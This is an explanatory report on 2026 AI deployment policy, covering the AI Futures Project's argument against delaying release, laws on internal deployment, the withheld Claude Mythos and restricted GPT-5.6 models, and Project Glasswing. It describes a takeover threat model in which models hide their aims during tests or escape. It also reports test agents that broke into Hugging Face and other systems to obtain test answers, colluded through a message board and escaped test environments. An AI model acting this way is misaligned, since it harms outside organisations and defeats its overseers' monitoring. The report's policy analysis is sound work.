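The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *Beware delaying public deployment* in mid-2026. The essay goes further than the earlier warnings, arguing that holding back a finished model can itself be harmful. Its reasoning about an AI takeover runs as follows:

1. A company uses an AI internally, and the AI does research that produces a more capable successor.
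2. The company releases the successor. If the successor is both able and inclined to seize control, it does so. If not, the company uses it for research and the cycle repeats.
3. The disaster happens after release, so that looks like the moment for a safety check. But the AI that did the research has already shaped its successor's goals.
4. By the time a successor is capable enough to take over, people are unlikely to be able to keep it from being released.

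The essay gives four reasons for the last step. The successor might behave well in tests while hiding its aims. It might outmanoeuvre its opponents in the political debate over its release. Competition would push the company to sell something so useful. Finally, the AI could escape, or a thief could steal the weights and release them.

An AI would need greater abilities to take over from inside a company than after release, so in theory a company could keep a dangerous model contained. The author thinks this is very unlikely to work. One reader of the essay replied that takeover by a model still inside the company is a much greater risk than takeover after release. If so, a check at release would come even later than the author assumes.

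The argument so far shows that checks at release are not enough, but it does not show that they do harm, since a late check may still catch something. To argue that they do harm, the essay relies on the problems caused by a wide gap between internal and public models. The public and its institutions have less time to understand what is coming. Fewer people have access to the strongest systems, which concentrates power. Outside safety researchers have to study weaker models and work without the best AI research assistants. People also lose tools that could help them work out what is true or reach agreements.

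The tentative recommendation is that companies and governments should not delay public deployment unless they also slow development and internal deployment. The condition matters because the gap is roughly the delay multiplied by the speed of progress, so a company that halves its research speed can wait twice as long before release without widening the gap.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim that public understanding makes research inside the companies safer. Releasing a model does not change the goals of later models, so it helps only if outside researchers find something the developer then uses, or if people who have seen the model demand limits on internal use. Governments responded after ChatGPT, but many of their measures applied only once a model was released. A narrower gap between internal and public models would give governments more time, but they might not use it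 well.

### Misuse, rival research and slower development

The essay's largest concession is about people who would use a model to make weapons or attack computers. The author thinks delaying the release of the first models that could help cause a catastrophe probably lowers the risk over weeks and months, but is unsure about one to five years. Delay holds back attackers, but it also holds back a wide range of defenders, and society learns less about what the models can do. Over longer periods, the author thinks delay is probably harmful. By then the worst weapons may be ones invented by superintelligent AI, and safety would depend more on how well society had managed the whole transition than on any particular defence against today's threats.

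The long-term judgement is the most speculative because it assumes that superintelligence will arrive and that wider access to earlier models helps people prepare for it. The short-term judgement doesn't depend on either assumption. Someone who doubts either one has more reason to delay.

The essay also considers a stricter form of delay, in which companies agree never to release their best models to the public, so that defenders always have stronger tools than attackers. Companies would lose a great deal of business, and all of them would have to keep to the agreement. If one then released a much stronger model after years of restraint, society would face a sudden jump in capability that it had not prepared for.

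The author thinks the biggest downside of release may be that it helps rivals' research. This partly undermines the essay's own aim, because a shorter lead makes it harder for the leading developer to slow its internal work. The author guesses that the benefits of release are still larger than the downsides but does not estimate the size of either.

Delaying a release might also be a first step towards delaying internal use or development. The author considers this "very possible" and asks people who support delays for that reason to admit it, at least to themselves. In 2026, for example, American export controls on Claude Fable may have delayed Anthropic's internal use of the model as well as its release. A delay could slow the company's own research, because an unreleased model earns no money for the next one, or speed it up, because it frees chips that customers would otherwise be using.

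### Release before research

A footnote to the essay makes the bolder proposal that, once models can do all or nearly all of AI research, companies should release each one to the public before using it for their own AI research. Outsiders would then see what the model could do before it helped design its successor. According to the footnote, internal use can help a company find out whether a model is aligned, but it would be better to hold the first trials where mistakes matter less than in AI research. The footnote adds that a model too dangerous to use either inside or outside the company may be too dangerous to train.

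No company is likely to do this alone. Its rivals could use the new model for their research before it did, unless safeguards reliably blocked such use. The proposal would also give attackers a very capable model at the earliest possible moment, which is the essay's largest concession. Staff start using models before training ends, so a regulator would have to decide when "research" with an unfinished model begins.

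Other proposals would slow developers' internal use of new models without requiring release. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a developer send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each model version it wants to use. Staff could use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at ten days and perhaps rising to 90. Training could continue in the meantime, because banning it would encourage companies to submit fewer versions. The same post quotes a stricter idea from the AI Futures Project, which would allow only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.

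These rules would limit how quickly improvements could build on one another. If each model had to wait 90 days before helping to create the next, there could be at most about four such steps a year; with a nine-month wait, there could be at most one every nine months. People could still improve a model in the ordinary way during the waiting period, and an auditor would need access to the company's computers to check whether staff were obeying the rules. But the wait would delay research at the stage the essay identifies as dangerous, without giving anything to rivals or attackers.

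### When legal duties begin

Laws passed before these proposals only partly cover internal deployment. The table, based mainly on Kwon and Casper's analysis, compares what the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require of the largest developers.

| Law | Duties during internal use | Further duties at release | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general account of safety procedures and reports of serious incidents, if the Act applies | A detailed report on the model's abilities and risks | Lawyers disagree about models that a company never releases |
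| SB 53 | A published plan for internal risks, confidential summaries every quarter, and incident reports within 15 days | A public report on the model | Nobody independently checks the summaries |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California, but with registration and a 72-hour limit for incident reports | A public report on the model | No protection for whistleblowers, and a link to New York is necessary |

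The European law is the hardest to interpret. It applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which seems to include internal deployment in the EU. But for general-purpose models, the relevant article mentions only placing them on the market. According to an explanatory passage, a model also counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think the law would therefore cover most models that companies use internally. The law exempts systems made purely for scientific research, but they think this exemption should not cover commercial work on the next model.

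Pistillo still calls it an open question whether the Act applies to internal deployment. According to *Generally Speaking* (2025), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the European Commission counts a model's life from its first large training run. If the Act covers a model, its duties therefore begin before release, but this does not establish whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the question became urgent in 2026, when OpenAI reported that a model it used only internally had played a large part in a break-in at another company.

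SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with internal use more directly. Both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, much as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, but they also set separate duties for internal use. A large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also review its risk assessments before releasing a model or using one "extensively" inside the company, though neither law defines "extensively".

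California's legislators weakened this part of SB 53 before passing it. An analysis by the California Assembly lists the changes. An earlier version would have made companies publish their risk assessments for internal models. The amended bill requires only summaries, which go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and stay confidential. The amendments also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The bill's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

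Quarterly summaries also work less well when progress is fast. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools. By March its abilities may have changed a great deal, even though the company can treat each change as too small to report. If research were going five times as fast as before, the three months between summaries would contain 15 months of progress at the earlier pace.

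Regulators also have trouble knowing what to ask about, since they may learn of an internal model only if the company reports it or an employee complains. New York's register will list the companies that build frontier models, but not which models they are using. None of the three laws requires a company to get permission before using a model for AI research.

The essay counts all three among the measures that might delay release without restricting internal work. That worry is fair for a law that made companies wait months for approval, but it seems exaggerated for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because a company that has already tested its model can write a report on it fairly quickly. The essay's objection to making developers liable for harm their models cause is stronger. Internal use rarely harms outsiders directly, so a company could reduce its liability by keeping a model private while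 continuing to use it for research.

Later American policy has followed the same pattern. In July 2026, the government was close to finishing a voluntary system for evaluating models before their public release, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). Illinois has adopted a law similar to California's. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a first step that generates evidence for later laws, and says California will still need to respond to AI that fully automates AI research. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), published by the Brennan Center for Justice, also calls for safeguards against risky uses of AI out of public view.

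### Access for selected outsiders

A company could let outside researchers, officials and evaluators use a model without releasing it to everyone. This would keep the model from rivals and attackers, the essay's two most serious concerns about release. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site who can see monitoring data as it comes in. The public benefits from these inspections without having access to the plants.

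Selected outsiders given access inside the company could also examine the version of a model that staff use, its permissions and what it has been doing in research, whereas customers see a finished product with its safeguards in place. In *AI 2027*, nobody could discover by using the public model, Agent-3-mini, that the internal model, Agent-4, was undermining safety research. Good inside access is therefore probably better than public release for detecting misalignment in an internal system.

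According to the essay, limited access brings some of the benefits of release but probably misses most of them, because a small group may not discover everything a model can do and most people would remain unaware of it. Before ChatGPT, for example, the public and most governments paid little attention to similar models that only programmers could use.

Limited access also does less to spread power. The company's chosen partner may gain a large advantage over everyone else, and the company can threaten to withdraw access. Outsiders who know about a model also don't always act on what they know. In *AI 2027*, fifty officials know about Agent-2 in early 2027, and the government responds mainly by tightening security. Outside evaluators later get one week with Agent-3-mini before its release. They find that, after some retraining, it can give amateurs detailed instructions for making a biological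 weapon, but OpenBrain releases it anyway.

Whether limited access is enough depends partly on which danger matters most. It looks adequate for finding a misaligned model, provided evaluators get access before the model starts doing research and can keep monitoring it. It looks much weaker against a company or government that wants to keep the benefits of AI for itself, because the people with access may be the ones who gain from secrecy.

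How much the public learns about an unreleased model also depends on what its evaluators are allowed to disclose. If they can publish their findings without the company's approval, the public can learn that a model is dangerous while attackers and rivals still cannot use it, though readers may take a written warning less seriously than something they have tried themselves. But if the evaluators have to keep their findings confidential, legislators are no better informed than Congress in the scenario *AI 2027*, which had to wait for a leak.

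## Claude Mythos, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: models held back in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to release it to the public. It did publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the card was 244 pages long and was Anthropic's first for a model it was not putting on general sale.

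The US government restricted two more models in June. It forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, a public model with similar abilities and stronger safeguards, and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

| Model | Who restricted it | Who could use it meanwhile | How long the public waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | About 50 organisations | 9 weeks, until Anthropic released Fable 5 |
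| Claude Fable 5 | The US government, by order | No customers | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | About 20 companies at first | 13 days |

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos

Anthropic was mainly worried about hacking. In tests, Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and often worked out how to exploit them without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rated other dangers as lower. The company thought the risk of a catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons would stay low even if everyone could use the model, though it was far from certain of this. It also noted that its safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos. Another company with a similar policy could have released an equally capable model.

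Anthropic spent much less time deciding whether its own staff could use the model. Staff got an early version on February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's systems. This was Anthropic's first such review, and it did not catch everything. The company later found problems in its safety processes, and early versions of the model took some actions that Anthropic considered worrying. The public got a model of this kind 15 weeks after staff did, and *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that such a gap can itself be harmful.

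Anthropic also judged that Mythos could not yet speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one, but it was less confident about this than it had been for any earlier model.

### Coordinated disclosure

Anthropic's plan for Mythos extended a common practice in computer security called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately. The maker writes a fix, called a patch, and users install it. The finder waits until then to publish the details, because attackers could use them against anyone without the patch. By convention, the finder waits 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch comes out if the maker finishes early.

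Unlike the delay that Szilard's friends proposed for papers on fission, this one gives people time to remove the danger.

Anthropic withheld both Mythos, a model that can find software flaws, and details of the flaws it had found. Anthropic argued in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that other developers would soon have models with similar skills, and that some might not take care to release them safely. If the makers of the most important software could use Mythos first, attackers would later find fewer flaws to exploit. How much this helps depends on how long competitors take to catch up and how many flaws defenders can fix in that time.

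The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic allowed them to use Mythos only for security work. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

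### How many flaws defenders fixed

Large companies benefited quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, including 400 serious ones, and its staff thought Mythos raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

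Open-source projects fared much worse. By May 22, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 of them, and Mythos had flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

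The backlog remained at the end of the summer. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public records almost five months after the launch. Less than a tenth of the company's 26,153 findings of all severities had reached a maintainer. Anthropic's ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421. Claude had also overstated the danger. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but the figures come from Anthropic's records.

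In May, Anthropic expected about 3,900 of the serious open-source flaws it had already found to prove genuine. Even at the higher count of 421 fixes every five months, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix them all, assuming they worked only on serious flaws. But the head start lasted only months. By late June OpenAI had GPT-5.6, which performed about as well as Mythos Preview on one test of hacking skill, and by September Anthropic was warning that a Chinese model rivalled Mythos.

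These projects therefore needed extra people to check and fix flaws more than they needed extra access to Mythos. Withholding the model for another month would have helped them only a little. Paying more people to do this work would probably have helped more, but the free use of the model that Anthropic offered was worth up to 25 times as much as its donations.

Models on general sale also helped defenders. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos, helped them patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic did not say how serious the flaws were, and companies can fix their own code faster than volunteers can handle reports from strangers. Anthropic also thought Project Glasswing had prompted many other organisations to check their software with generally available models, so announcing Mythos probably helped some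 defenders who never had access to it.

### Objections to Project Glasswing

Ten days after the announcement, the security specialist Bruce Schneier posted *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay he had written with David Lie, on his blog, Schneier on Security. They thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but had shown the public only its successes. Anthropic had reported that human experts agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings in a sample of 198, but not how often the model raised false alarms. A model that finds thousands of real flaws is much less useful, and much less dangerous, if people have to pick them out from many thousands of false ones.

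Anthropic partly answered this in May, when it reported that more than 90% of the open-source findings that people had checked were real. The UK's AI Security Institute had also found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. But results varied between projects. Mythos reported five flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to Garrity, curl's lead developer concluded that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

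In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was still asking people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, which the British institute's tests appear to contradict. His complaint about missing details is stronger. Anthropic could not describe unfixed flaws without helping attackers, but it could have published better totals. Garrity's difficulty in reconciling its records suggests that it did not keep careful count.

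Schneier and Lie also noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. If attackers could do the same, withholding Mythos protected less than Anthropic implied. But recognising a flaw is easier once somebody has published where to look, so these results are weak evidence of how many new flaws the smaller models could find.

Schneier and Lie's other main objection was that a private company had decided whose software to protect first. The partners were mostly large technology companies, but medical devices, industrial machinery and small banks' software also have flaws. An attacker who knew one of these fields well could use a model like Mythos to find them. Schneier and Lie wanted independent audits, more published data and funded access for researchers in such fields, but they did not ask Anthropic to release Mythos to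 everyone.

Anthropic's choice of partners was still defensible as a first step, because fixing a flaw in Windows or Linux protects a huge number of people. In October the company replaced the arrangement with three levels of access that security professionals could apply for. This let in more defenders, but Anthropic still decided who qualified.

Altman dismissed the warnings about Mythos as "fear-based marketing". Anthropic did gain publicity and probably customers from them, much as OpenAI had when it withheld GPT-2. But by mid-April OpenAI had restricted its own security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and at the end of the month Altman announced that only approved users would get its successor. Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026) describes that decision as a response to Mythos. A company can exaggerate a real danger to sell its products, and the thousands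 of confirmed flaws suggest that this one was real. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) thought the restriction was justified.

### The June executive order

On June 2, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, President Trump signed an order on advanced AI and computer security. His administration had revoked Biden's reporting rules on its first day, so the order was a striking change. Anthropic had been working with officials on the new approach for about six weeks.

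The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* instructs agencies to develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before offering the models to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials.

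All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. Officials had argued for weeks about how strict to be. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14.

Parts of the order address the weaknesses of Project Glasswing. The order created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, check that they are real and distribute patches. It also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including access to frontier models where appropriate. These are some of the organisations that Schneier and Lie feared would have to wait.

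However, the order deals only with hacking. It would not cover a model that could help design a biological weapon, or one that pursued goals its developer did not intend, unless the model was also good at hacking. The 30-day period is also tied to a planned release, so a company that kept a model for its own AI research could go on using it without showing it to anyone.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic wrote on May 22 that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model as capable as Mythos to the public, but it released one, Fable 5, 18 days later. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, a new restricted version, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). When someone asked Fable for risky help with hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, Anthropic's filters passed the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.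 Anthropic also made Fable give worse answers about building powerful AI models, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, so it was trying to release the model without giving rivals much help.

The filters also blocked many harmless requests, which Anthropic accepted in order to make the model's other abilities widely available. It had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before release. American officials, the British institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them. The short gap between Anthropic's warning and the release may therefore reflect rapid progress on the safeguards. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares and competing with OpenAI for customers, which gave it a reason to judge the safeguards generously.

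Fable 5 was on sale for three days. On June 12, after outside researchers had found a weakness in its safeguards, the US government barred foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. This was the first time a government had caused a company to suspend general access to a model.

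Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. It argued that the weakness was narrow, and that withdrawing every model with such a weakness would stop nearly all releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that, in further tests, several weaker models, including ones from OpenAI and Moonshot, could give the same help. If so, the order kept very little from attackers. Defenders who had been using Mythos 5 also lost access to it, and American partners waited two weeks to get it back.

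Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and officials had reasonable grounds for caution. They could not know within days whether the weakness was isolated, and a temporary suspension is easier to reverse than a successful attack on a power grid. However, they did not publish their reasoning, which weakened their case.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls four days later, and Fable returned on July 1. Anthropic had added a filter that fixed the reported weakness but blocked ordinary programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

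The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, which made it one of the few government measures to limit a company's internal use of a model. But it restricted access by nationality rather than by use, so it did not stop American employees from using the model for AI research.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to US officials for about a month when they asked the company to limit the launch. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like". Officials had evidently used Anthropic's announcement as a standard for judging OpenAI's model.

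On June 26, OpenAI gave about 20 companies, each approved by the government, access to the three versions of GPT-5.6, of which Sol was the strongest. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that OpenAI had expected it might need to release the model in stages, but not under limits this strict.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI described the restriction as a short-term step and objected to making it the normal procedure, arguing that this kind of process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and foreign partners. It also considered Sol better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, Sol found bugs and some parts of an attack, but did not build a full working attack by itself.

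Quartz (2026) reported that the administration then approved a broad release, which began on July 9. The thirteen-day delay was too short to help or harm defenders much. Maintainers took about two weeks on average to patch a single serious flaw that Mythos had found. OpenAI could test its safeguards in that time, but software makers could not repair a large share of their code.

OpenAI's stronger objection was to what the government might do next time. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who called the arrangement an improvised licensing system, with no published standards and no way to appeal. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, thought such a system had existed informally since Mythos.

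Such a system could also concentrate power, because officials who decide in private which companies may use the strongest AI could favour their friends or punish their critics. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. There is no proof that this dispute influenced the Fable order, but without published rules, outsiders could not rule it out.

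Amodei called for mandatory testing of frontier models, and Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases. The company asked for a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", with the same rules for every frontier developer. OpenAI also asked for a repeatable process. Both companies would benefit from predictable rules, and large companies can afford tests that might keep smaller rivals out. But outsiders could check a public standard more easily than private negotiations over each model.

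### Whether withholding Mythos drew more scrutiny

The US government reacted faster to Mythos than to ChatGPT. Biden signed an order on AI 11 months after ChatGPT came out, while Trump signed one eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. Trump's order came a week before the public could use Fable, so public release cannot explain it. The timing fits Roytburg and Nolan's report that the hacking abilities of Mythos and OpenAI's security models had caused concern in Washington.

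Officials would probably have reacted strongly to any model with Mythos's abilities, released or not. Withholding a model does not attract this kind of attention by itself. OpenAI also announced and withheld GPT-2, but no binding rule can be traced to it. GPT-2 could write plausible fake news, whereas Mythos found flaws in software that governments and banks used every day. Microsoft, Apple and other partners could also test Anthropic's claims on their own products.

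Earlier public releases had also helped prepare officials for these models. The American centre that tested Fable's safeguards grew out of the safety institute that the government announced a year after ChatGPT's release. By 2026, most officials had probably used a chatbot, so an announcement about an unreleased model may have convinced more of them than it would have in 2022.

There is little sign that Mythos alarmed the public. In Pew's surveys, concern about AI hardly changed between June 2025 and June 2026. As in 2023, companies and specialists persuaded officials without much pressure from voters, but in 2026 they could do so without releasing the model to the public.

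The announcement of Mythos led to a voluntary system for testing models, while the release of Fable led within days to a binding order to Anthropic. Governments find it harder to ignore a model that the public can already use. But officials acted on GPT-5.6 before its release, so by late June they no longer needed a public product to prompt them.

### Attack and defence once such models were public

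By July 9, 93 days after the announcement of Mythos, both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on general sale. The makers of important software had therefore received about as much warning as coordinated disclosure normally gives them for a single flaw. Most of the open-source findings had not yet reached anyone who could fix them.

Stronger models also make the time after a patch comes out more dangerous. A patch can reveal the flaw it repairs, and many users take days or weeks to install it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write working attack code for a publicly known Windows flaw. The convention of waiting 45 days after a patch before publishing a flaw's details does not help much if attackers can work them out that quickly. Fable's safeguards are meant to block such work, but they don't apply to other developers' models.

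The Windows test shows what attackers could do with an unguarded model, but not how often they have succeeded. Keeping a long list of unreported flaws is also risky, because other people can discover the same ones. Garrity found 18 that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. A criminal with a capable model could also find a flaw that Anthropic has not yet reported, and would not alert the maintainers.

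In May, Anthropic advised software makers to issue security fixes faster and network owners to install them sooner, to shorten the dangerous period. It also recommended protections that work even when a fix is late, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. Organisations that are slow to update depend most on these protections.

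## The 2026 incidents in testing and the pause in releases

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing entered other organisations' computer systems, though neither company intended this. Some of the models were never meant for public release, so the reaction to these incidents helps show whether people can learn about dangerous AI without one.

### What happened and who disclosed it

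Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that AI agents had attacked it. It had reported the attack to the police without knowing whose agents they were. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, and the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test.

The agents ran on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on general sale since July 9, though the test used a version with weaker safeguards. OpenAI first described the other as a "pre-release model", then said a week later that it was a research prototype the company had never planned to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* concluded that the prototype was the main cause.

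OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarises an investigation of the incident by the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent posting on a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used such a board to cheat on the test together, and about 700 took part in the attack. A monitoring tool also raised an alert on June 27, but staff on duty decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

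Anthropic then checked its own records and reported on July 30 that Claude models had compromised three outside organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. It blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release to the public. The earliest case dated from April (Willison, 2026). None of the three organisations had noticed anything, and Anthropic had yet to contact one of them when it published its account, according to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*. In September Anthropic found a fourth case (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

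On June 19 an internal OpenAI agent that was supposed to be researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12 but did not email the responsible agency until September 10, almost three months after the break-in. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days later.

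| Incident | Was the model public? | Who disclosed it | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | GPT-5.6 Sol was, but the prototype was not | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI did so 24 days after its June alert |
| Three Anthropic cases | Opus 4.7 was, Mythos 5 was restricted, and the third was internal | Anthropic | At least three months for the earliest |
| Medicare portal | No | OpenAI, by email to the agency | 83 days after the break-in |

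Keeping these models from the public would not have prevented the incidents, because the agents were working for the companies that built them. Releasing them sooner would not have helped either, because customers would have used versions with more safeguards and OpenAI never meant to sell the prototype.

Released models helped one of the victims, Hugging Face. When OpenAI's staff got in touch, the company had already begun containing the attack and reconstructing it with its own open-source models. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its restricted security programme only afterwards.

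### How the companies responded

Both companies tightened their monitoring. OpenAI's new tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, a transfer it had begun in April (Fortune (2026)).

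By early August, staff at frontier companies had launched a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for controls on the pace of AI development itself. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered both the petition and the break-ins.

In September, Amodei (2026) took up the petition's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He acknowledged that it had hurt nobody and cost little, but feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar, more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

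Amodei proposed that every frontier company allow embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to allowing the evaluators. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

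The incidents do not explain all of this. In early June, before either company had disclosed them, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to be able to slow or pause AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasted this statement with a report in which OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, had to set the rules.

Altman's position changed more noticeably. By the end of November he and Brockman were calling for limits on how capable AI becomes. But he still thought developers could make AI safe only through contact with reality, so he had become more cautious about the speed of development than about release.

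### Inquiries in three jurisdictions

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI by mid-October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It acted under its power to police unfair or deceptive business practices, which exists mainly to protect consumers. That power is better suited to misleading claims about products than to accidents in a company's laboratory.

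Reuters reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought a research exemption placed such tests outside the AI Act. The investigations could help settle whether the law covers models that a company uses only internally.

Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and its government plans an AI safety law for 2027. Much of the anger there was about how long OpenAI took to report the break-in, which the prime minister called "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*).

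These governments were responding to what companies did inside their own testing systems, which few of the measures adopted after ChatGPT's release had covered. By early December, none of the inquiries had produced a binding rule.

### What the autumn polls can show

In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found 73% somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive answers in each.

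The 30-point gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and the 43% in YouGov's poll of June 2025 does not measure a rise in fear of extinction, because YouGov asked whether AI would cause the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether it could threaten human survival, which is easier to agree with. In 2023, 61% of Americans had already agreed with a similarly loose statement.

Even a properly measured rise in concern would have many possible causes. Americans protested against data centres across the country in July. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and AI was an issue in the November election campaign. People were also using more capable models themselves, so release may have contributed to their concern along with the incidents.

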